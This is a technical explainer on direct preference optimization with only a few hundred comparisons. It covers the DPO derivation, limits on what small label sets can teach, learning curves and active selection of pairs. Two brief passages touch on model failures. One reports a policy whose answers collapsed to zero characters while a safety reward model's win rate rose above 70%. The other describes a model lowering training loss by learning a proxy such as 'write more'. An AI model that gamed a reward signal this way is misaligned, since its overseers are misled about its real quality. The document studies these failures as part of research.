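# Preference optimization with a few hundred comparisons: methods and failure modes

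## Preference optimization and what a comparison tells the model

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Each training example, called a preference pair or comparison, consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers use the method late in training, once the model can already write fluent answers, to shape qualities that people recognize but struggle to define, such as helpfulness or sound clinical judgement. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from an answer, so developers use recorded preferences instead.

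Most published studies train models on tens of thousands of preference pairs. In a specialist field, where only a few experts can judge the answers, only a few hundred pairs may be available. The problems that arise with so few pairs are largely due to how the training procedure uses each one.

### Where the pairs come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for any answer of normal length, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities and is often −100 or lower. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, written π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x.

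Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training then changes one copy of the resulting model, called the policy. Another copy, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed, and the policy should stay close to it. SFT is hard to skip. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, applied preference training directly to a raw 7-billion-parameter model, the model learned nothing useful from the feedback.

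In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks the better one. Comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than scoring each on an absolute scale, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It is also much easier than writing a good answer, and the labeller doesn't have to be good at the task, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, a cardiologist can choose between two discharge summaries much faster than they can write one.

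A binary choice gives no precise information about the strength of a preference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses this limitation. A pair in which one answer recommends a fatal dose produces the same kind of dataset entry as a pair in which one answer has a clumsy sentence.

Comparison labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions. Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the comparison is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on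 the easiest.

Pairs also differ in where their answers came from. Answers sampled from the model in training are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. A label applies directly only to the two answers the labeller compared, so if the model in training would almost never write either of them, the label can improve the model's output only through generalization. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference model for direct preference optimization (DPO), the method derived below. Where they had no access to that model, they first fine-tuned their own on the preferred answers, which narrows the gap between the two models.

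### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

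If two answers have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of picking the answer with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because only the difference enters the formula. The derivation of DPO depends on this property, though it also means that the data can never determine the absolute level of the reward.

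Given a reward, the aim is a policy that earns a lot of it without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, taken over answers the policy would write. It equals zero only when the two distributions match. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training shifts the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The constant β sets the penalty per nat. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward answers whose estimated reward is wrong, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

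Before 2023, the usual way to pursue this objective was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model on the comparisons. They then had the policy generate answers, scored them with the reward model, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. DPO pursues the same objective with one loss computed directly on the pairs.

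### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts by solving the objective on paper. Writing the KL term out as an average and dividing through by −β turns the maximization into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

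$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the minimum is reached when the KL term is zero, which happens when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

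Nobody can compute π* this way, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any reward can thus be written in terms of its optimal policy. The expression includes the term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so this term cancels.

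What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one. The log-ratio margin, h, is how much more the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

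Under Bradley-Terry the probability of the label that the labeller actually gave is σ(βh). Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h).$$

This is the logistic loss used in ordinary classification. The quantity β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of an answer and replaces the separate reward model. The difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers is βh.

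### One pair by hand

The log probabilities below are invented values for a pair partway through training. β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues and the setting used for Zephyr.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −120 | −115 |
| Log probability, policy | −118 | −121 |
| Log ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −6 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log ratio) | +0.2 | −0.6 |

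The margin h is 2 − (−6) = 8. The implicit rewards differ by 0.8, so the predicted probability of the expert's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so h was zero, the predicted probability was 0.5, and the loss was ln 2 = 0.69.

The reference model gave the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the preferred one, and the policy now gives the preferred answer about 20 times the probability of the rejected one. This is a large change by ordinary standards, but the loss has fallen by less than half. At this β, h would have to reach 22 to predict the label with 90% confidence, and 46 to predict it with 99% confidence.

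The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, shows how the pair acts on the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each step raises the preferred answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−βh) scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.31 in the example, and close to zero once the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues judged this factor important because a method that raised one probability and lowered the other without it produced summaries that repeated a single word. The factor never reaches zero, so on a pair labelled only once, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses this weakness with a squared loss that sets a finite target for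 the margin.

A larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, DPO has no ongoing control over this distance during training, whereas reinforcement learning applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout. The preference pairs and the chosen β together determine the policy DPO trains toward.

### Training fewer weights

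With a small budget, practitioners often train only a small set of added weights. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference model. Removing the added matrices recovers the reference model at any time, which suits DPO because its loss needs log probabilities from both the policy and the reference model.

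### One bit at a time

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known dataset for this kind of training, gives a sense of the usual scale. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues kept the top-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. This produced about 64,000 pairs, all off-policy and none labelled by a person.

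Human-labelled sets are large too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) says preference datasets range from roughly 10,000 to 300,000 examples. Two early human-labelled sets had 64,000 pairs for summarization and 16,000 for web-assisted question answering. A specialist set of 300 is about one two-hundredth the size of Zephyr's. More computing power does not close the gap, because generating answers is relatively cheap and the human labels are the bottleneck, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) emphasizes.

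A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. The two answers contain far more, but the expert did not write them, and only the choice between them depends on what the expert wants. (A model can also learn by example from a stronger model's off-policy answers, but it learns that model's habits.) In practice a label carries less than a bit. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers erred independently, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each labeller gives the majority's verdict about 84% of the time. Each label would then carry roughly 0.36 bits, and three hundred labels would carry a little over 100 bits, about as much as 13 characters of plain text.

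Fine-tuning can adjust billions of parameters, far more than the number of bits in a few hundred comparisons. LoRA narrows this gap but doesn't come close to closing it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes a similar count for reinforcement learning, taking one bit per attempted problem. A run of 320,000 attempts supplied at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. At one bit per comparison, 300 pairs would give that LoRA one bit for every 10,000 parameters.

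Three hundred noiseless labels could in principle single out one rule from 2³⁰⁰ candidates, but only if each pair split the remaining candidates in half. Unselected pairs don't do this, because many of them repeat the same contrast. Suppose a pharmacist labels 300 pairs of answers about drug interactions and always prefers the answer that names the dangerous combination. In this set, those answers also happen to be longer, and most of them end by telling the patient to call a doctor. The rules "name the interaction", "write more" and "tell them to call a doctor" then predict nearly the same labels. The DPO loss can't distinguish between these rules, and its gradient pushes the model towards all of them at once. A model that has mostly learned to write more can therefore reach a low training loss and appear successful.

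Large datasets carry the same risk, and their builders take steps to reduce it. Cui and colleagues mixed models of different sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers and could not serve as a proxy for quality. That kind of variety is fairly easy to get with 64,000 prompts. When there are only 300, a handful of pairs may be all that distinguishes the expert's rule from an accidental one, and a few wrong labels among those pairs can lead the model to learn the accidental rule.

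Preference optimization with a few hundred comparisons is worth attempting because pre-training and SFT have already given the policy most of the behaviour the expert wants, and the pairs need only adjust it. How far they can safely adjust it depends on how many there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

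## How much a few hundred comparisons can teach

A team about to pay an expert for 300 labels needs a rough idea of the most those labels could achieve. Aouad and colleagues used a deliberately simplified model of the problem to derive an upper limit on the improvement. In practice, the results of DPO runs on small datasets range from no measurable change to a clear gain.

### A ceiling on the improvement

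The simplified model starts with a large pool of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. An annotator compares M pairs from the pool, and the trained policy then picks a relevant answer while staying within K nats of the reference model. The reference model picks without regard to the true rewards, so it earns μ on average. Whatever the trained policy earns above μ is the gain, and it satisfies

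$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K limits how far the policy can move, and log(1 + 2pM) limits how much the comparisons reveal about a given prompt. The smaller of the two is the overall limit.

The KL limit holds because high rewards are rare. The reward of the reference model's answer follows the original Gaussian, so a policy can increase its average reward only by shifting probability towards the few answers in the upper tail. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain from a shift of a given KL to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

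The data limit follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which 2pM on average are relevant to a new prompt. Because rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, and each of those has an expected reward of μ. The policy's best option is therefore to pick the best relevant answer among those compared, or an unlabelled one if they are all below average. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log n), and counting the unlabelled fallback as one more option gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This calculation assumes the policy knows every compared answer's reward exactly, so within the simplified model no training method, including DPO, can exceed this limit.

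Suppose that 1% of answers are relevant to a typical prompt, so p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared answers relevant to a prompt (2pM) | KL budget they support | Ceiling on the gain | Expected best of that many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 1.9 nats | 2.0σ | 1.3σ |
| 3,000 | 60 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ | 3.7σ |

Ten times as many labels raise the ceiling by less than half, and a thousand times as many roughly double it. Three hundred pairs support a KL budget of about 2 nats. A policy that kept only one-seventh of the reference model's answers, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence of 1.9 nats from that model. Moving the policy further from the reference model can't raise the ceiling, and it can lower true quality when the reward estimate is imperfect.

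The formula overestimates for small sets. The best of six draws averages 1.3σ above the mean, well short of 2.0σ, though an answer at 1.3σ would still beat about 90% of what the reference model writes.

### How far to trust the ceiling

All these figures depend on p, which nobody can measure directly. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. A set of pairs about one narrow clinical question should have a higher p than a set spanning all of medicine. The formula depends only on the product pM, so 300 pairs at p = 0.1 have the same ceiling as 3,000 pairs at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, the ceiling for 300 pairs falls to 1.0σ and the budget falls to half a nat.

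The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. A language model that learns to favour answers naming a dangerous drug interaction can apply that preference to answers no expert has compared. A pretrained model could therefore exceed the ceiling when one simple rule explains most of the labels. Real rewards also aren't Gaussian. For the four prompts whose rewards Aouad and colleagues plotted, the distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

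The ceiling also doesn't guarantee any gain. To prove that a policy can come close to it, Aouad and colleagues have the annotator compare every pair within a small group of answers, which reveals their full ranking. With 300 comparisons, the group can hold only 24 answers, and at p = 0.01, none of them would be relevant for most prompts. The proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which at this p means at least 80,000 comparisons.

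Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the slow growth, but under conditions very different from a small DPO run. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human labeller and trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each smaller model either to select the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers (best-of-N selection) or to reweight the samples towards high scores (tilting), and recorded the highest true reward reached on 128 new prompts. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the flattening is better established than its exact shape.

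The smallest run took its 600 comparisons from two prompts and updated the weights once, so it's a poor guide to training on 300 comparisons spread over 300 prompts. The figure of 2 nats is only a starting point for a DPO run and should be revised once there are test results.

### Sonnets and GPT-2

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran DPO on as few as 65 pairs. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write the last eleven lines of a Shakespeare sonnet given the first three. They used 131 sonnets for training and 12 for development.

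In every pair, the preferred answer was Shakespeare's own text and the rejected one came from the model. Feng and Yang sampled ten continuations per prompt and discarded any that were nearly identical to the original or too different from it. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

One set had 97 pairs built from the sonnets used in SFT. DPO on this set raised the score by 0.19, to 41.94. For a second set, Feng and Yang kept half of the sonnets out of SFT and built 65 pairs from them. DPO on these pairs raised the score by 0.28, to 41.74. They expanded this second set to 325 pairs by matching each of the 65 prompts with five rejected continuations instead of one. With 325 pairs, no epoch of DPO improved on the SFT model's 41.46, which they describe as a collapse.

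Both gains are within the noise. When Feng and Yang sampled from one SFT model with 20 random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.28. They also reported the best epoch for each set, which makes small differences look larger. Holding sonnets back for the 65 pairs lowered the starting score to 41.46, compared with 41.75 for SFT on all the data, so DPO only recovered what the model had lost by not training on those sonnets directly.

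Feng and Yang attribute the failure of the 325 pairs to the narrow range of prompts. The extra pairs contained no new prompts and no new preferred answers. Their rejected answers were also closer to Shakespeare's text than the original rejected answers, so they contrasted less with the preferred ones. But the larger set also meant five times as many updates per epoch, so overtraining could have produced the same result. The loss they print also omits the reference model's probabilities, which DPO normally uses to keep the model close to its starting point. Whichever cause dominated, 325 pairs from 65 prompts provide less information than 325 independent comparisons.

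The tiny gains are weaker evidence about larger models, because DPO shifts a model toward the better answers it can already write, and GPT-2 couldn't write good sonnets. One of its lines reads "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs". More pairs didn't help much on the other task, paraphrase detection, either. GPT-2 learned that task from 283,011 labelled examples, and adding DPO after SFT raised its accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%. Those pairs only restated the labels that SFT had already used.

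### Learning curves on newer models

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) give the most detailed curve for plain DPO in *When Do Model Internals Help?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often it gave harmful help in response to prompts designed to suppress refusals. The rate before training was 34.9%. They drew one series of training sets from the full dataset and another from a filtered subset in which every pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one.

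| Pairs | Harmful answers, full dataset | Harmful answers, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | n/a |

Training on 100 or 200 pairs has almost no effect. Far fewer pairs are needed when they are filtered. Training on 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as training on 40,000 pairs from the full dataset, which reached 12.2%.

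However, the small amount of training in the smallest runs can explain the flat start. Guan and colleagues always trained for two passes through the data in batches of 256 pairs, so a run on 200 pairs made only two updates to the weights, while a run on 2,000 made about 15. The curve therefore reflects both more labels and more training, and 200 pairs might have achieved more with smaller batches or additional passes.

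Other results at around 1,000 pairs look much better. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) used DPO to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on about 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, covering mathematics, code, technical questions, therapy and general helpfulness. A language model judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's on 61% to 81% of test prompts, though the 61% figure comes from only 44 prompts.

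The results of these two studies differ partly because they measure different things. A win rate can reach 70% when most answers improve slightly, whereas resisting an attack requires the model to change its behaviour completely on a given prompt. A team that wants better-organized reports can therefore expect progress sooner than a team that wants to eliminate a dangerous error.

Gains are smaller on tests with right answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 pairs picked from 16,500 for their large differences in quality. Accuracy rose by up to 2.3 percentage points in mathematics and by less than one point in science. With 5,000 selected pairs, the model came within 0.65 points of the full set's result on hard mathematics problems.

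Performance gains often level off after the first few thousand pairs. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports no significant difference between training DPO on 5,000 pairs and on 20,000. For tuning a model to individual preferences, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) reports that using fewer than about 1,000 examples gives worse results and using more brings no noticeable benefit.

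A curve from a single run can mislead because results depend on which pairs are sampled. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, repeated their DPO experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model with three random draws of the data. One run diverged noticeably from the other two at sizes between 27,000 and 54,000 pairs. With only a few hundred pairs, the choice of sample can affect results much more.

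### When a small set is enough

Small sets of comparisons work best when the model already writes the desired kind of answer some of the time. DPO only reweights what the reference model writes, so it must raise the probability of a very rare answer by a huge factor to make it common. If a fraction f of the reference model's answers are acceptable, a policy that writes only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/f) nats from the reference model.

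When one answer in seven is acceptable, the required shift is 1.9 nats, which 300 pairs can support at p = 0.01. When one in a hundred is acceptable, the shift is 4.6 nats and requires about 5,000 pairs by the same formula. At one in a thousand, it is 6.9 nats and requires about 50,000 pairs. These are rough numbers from a simplified model, but they suggest a quick check before labelling begins. The team can sample 20 answers to each of a few typical prompts and ask the expert how many are acceptable.

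Tone, length, format and caution usually pass this check. In *DEPO* (2025), for instance, training on 245 samples improved one measure of efficiency by more than 10% for agents carrying out tasks in a simulated world, and training on about four times as many improved it by nearly 60%. The agents had already learned the tasks from demonstrations, so they only had to learn to do them more efficiently. The method uses its own objective instead of plain DPO.

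Even gains in reasoning can come from ability the model already had. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on answers written by a 4-billion-parameter one. Its math accuracy rose slightly above the starting level of 71.1% even when the preferred answers were wrong and the rejected ones were right, and such pairs are very unlikely to have taught the model new math.

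Comparisons are poorly suited to teaching a model new facts. If a model doesn't know that two drugs interact, it will rarely write an answer that says so, and when both answers omit the interaction, choosing between them doesn't teach the model the fact. Experts can add the fact by writing answers for SFT, though each answer takes them longer than a comparison. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models to identify themes in text using 100 to 900 written examples, and most of the improvement came by about 300.

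Judgement that varies from case to case is also hard to learn from a small set, even when the model can already produce good answers. A preference for shorter answers is one rule, and every pair provides evidence for it. A specialist's sense of when to order a scan may involve dozens of rules, each appearing in only a few of 300 pairs. Broad helpfulness is hard to learn for the same reason. In *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 pairs, needed an additional technique to match one trained on 25%.

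If one or two rules would explain most of the expert's choices, a written instruction may work better than training. Krishnan and colleagues tested this with only 20 pairs per dataset. A language model read the pairs and proposed rules to explain the choices. The procedure then removed duplicates, checked the rules against other labelled pairs, and put the best ones in a system prompt, which precedes every request. With this prompt, the original model beat the version trained on about 1,000 pairs in 71% to 83% of comparisons on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, general helpfulness, it won 58%, which could be chance. On that dataset, the prompted model won only 55% of comparisons against the original model without the prompt, while DPO won 70%.

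The size of the prompt's advantage is doubtful. Krishnan and colleagues used one untuned DPO recipe, and for each dataset they reported whichever rule-writing model did best. In their checks on three datasets, the judge picked the answer known to be preferred only 60% to 70% of the time. Its verdicts on technical questions were also inconsistent, since the prompt won 83% of comparisons against DPO yet beat the original model less often than DPO did. Even so, the experiment is easy to repeat with an expert as judge, and if the prompt falls short, the 20 labelled pairs can still go into the training set.

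## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

A model can write thousands of candidate pairs overnight, but the expert will label only a few hundred. Active selection uses a scoring rule to pick the pairs whose labels should improve the model most. The simplest alternative is to pick pairs at random, which requires no scoring and is hard to outperform.

### The selection loop

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, adapted active selection to DPO. Their procedure works in rounds:

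1. Draw a large random batch of prompts from a pool.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each prompt.
3. Score every pair with a selection rule.
4. Send the pairs with the highest scores to the labeller.
5. Retrain the policy with DPO on all the labels collected so far.
6. Return to the first step with the new policy, until the label budget runs out.

Each round in their experiments used 128 labels. In one version, where the task was to summarize Reddit posts, they ranked 8,192 prompts, kept the top 2,048, generated two answers to each and had the 128 highest-scoring pairs labelled. They restarted training from the original weights every round so that differences between runs would reflect the choice of pairs and not the training history.

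The policy generates new answers in every round, which keeps the pairs on-policy. But the expert has to come back for several sessions, with a training run between them.

### Scoring a pair before anyone labels it

Muldrew and colleagues tested two scores, separately and together. Predictive entropy applies to a prompt and measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers. They estimated it from N = 8 sampled answers:

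$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^n \mid x).$$

This score also favours prompts with long answers, and it gives no indication of whether the policy ranks those answers as the labeller would.

The other score is |βh|, the size of the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, or implicit reward margin. The rule ignores the sign because the pair is scored before anyone knows which answer the labeller will prefer. If the margin is large and the labeller prefers the answer that the policy ranks lower, DPO makes a large correction. With a margin of 2, the factor that scales the gradient is 0.88 when the policy's ranking is wrong and 0.12 when it is right. With no margin, the factor is 0.5 whichever answer the labeller prefers. Large-margin pairs therefore produce a larger average factor only if the policy ranks more than half of them wrongly, which becomes less likely as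 training succeeds.

This rule also can't help in the first round, when every margin is still zero, so a team that plans to collect all its labels in one session gains nothing from it.

Other rules try to estimate how much a label would reveal. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) scores a pair by the expected information gain about the parameters of a separate preference model. A pair scores high if, among several versions of that model that fit the existing labels, half give high probability to one answer and half to the other, because a label would rule out many of them. If every version gives the two answers even odds, the pair is probably a close call and scores near zero. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) proposes a related score for DPO that uses confidence intervals around the implicit reward.

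Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, built a score from gradients. For each pair they compute φ, the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, which describes how the pair would change the model's weights. A matrix V adds up φφᵀ for all the pairs chosen so far, and a new pair's score is

$$\sqrt{\varphi^{\top} V^{-1} \varphi}.$$

The score is high when φ points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and the first nine pairs all have the same φ, of length 1. A tenth pair with that φ scores 1/√10, or about 0.32, while a pair with a perpendicular φ of the same length scores 1. If nine pairs have already contrasted an answer that names a drug interaction with one that doesn't, the rule will tend to select pairs that differ in some other way.

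The same idea appears in experimental design, the statistics of planning measurements. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of V by one plus the squared score. Always picking the pair with the highest score is therefore a step-by-step version of D-optimal design, which chooses measurements to make that determinant as large as possible.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues use only the gradients of the LoRA weights and compress them to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also rescale each gradient to length 1, because shorter answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

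### Gains at a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues reported results for budgets of 128 to 768 labels, with nine random seeds per run. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The table gives win rates against the untrained model for reviews and against human-written summaries for posts.

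| Labels | Reviews: random | Reviews: margin | Reviews: entropy and margin | Summaries: random | Summaries: margin | Summaries: entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| 384 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% | 56% | 60% | 59% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

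The standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.2 points, so most of the gains beyond the first round are real. On reviews, choosing by margin reduced the number of labels needed by about a third, with 512 working almost as well as 768 random ones. Choosing by entropy alone did little better than choosing at random. These results may not hold for more complex tasks or larger models, since writing a positive review is close to following a single rule and both models are small by current standards.

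Lin and colleagues used even smaller batches and larger models (Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B). In each round they generated 3,000 candidate pairs from 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the pairs. Models trained on pairs chosen by their gradient rule gave answers with higher average rewards than models trained on randomly chosen pairs, on both summaries and long-form questions. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the answers, which makes the test easier than one with an independent judge.

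The margin rule was less reliable in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where it worked well on Gemma but did worse than random choice on Llama-2. They suggest that in later rounds the model already ranks most large-margin pairs correctly, so labelling them adds little. They also note that the differences between selection methods tend to shrink as models get larger.

### When random choice does as well

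*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination of entropy and margin on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs during training, and ran each setting with three seeds. In the results below, GPT-5-mini was both labeller and judge. The first three rows come from training on harmlessness and the last from training on general instruction-following.

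| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Win rates are against the SFT model, and the benchmark change is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests of general ability. Random selection gave a higher win rate with every model, while active selection preserved general ability slightly better. When reward models supplied the labels instead, each method did better in some cases. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers already make informative pairs, so a selection rule can add little.

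Active selection did help in some runs that were prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with labels from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, its benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random selection and +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. One ruined run and two normal ones would produce a spread that wide across three seeds. In one collapse of this model, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%.

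Active selection doesn't reliably prevent collapse. On instruction-following with a weak reward model as labeller, Llama-3.2-3B's score changed by −9.42 ± 18.90 points under active selection and +1.11 ± 0.57 under random selection. In other settings, models collapsed under both methods.

A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took without it. The extra time matters when a program does the labelling. An expert who needs five minutes per comparison would take 25 hours to label 300, and active selection would add only 17 minutes of computing over six cycles. The stronger objection to active selection is that it may not improve the model.

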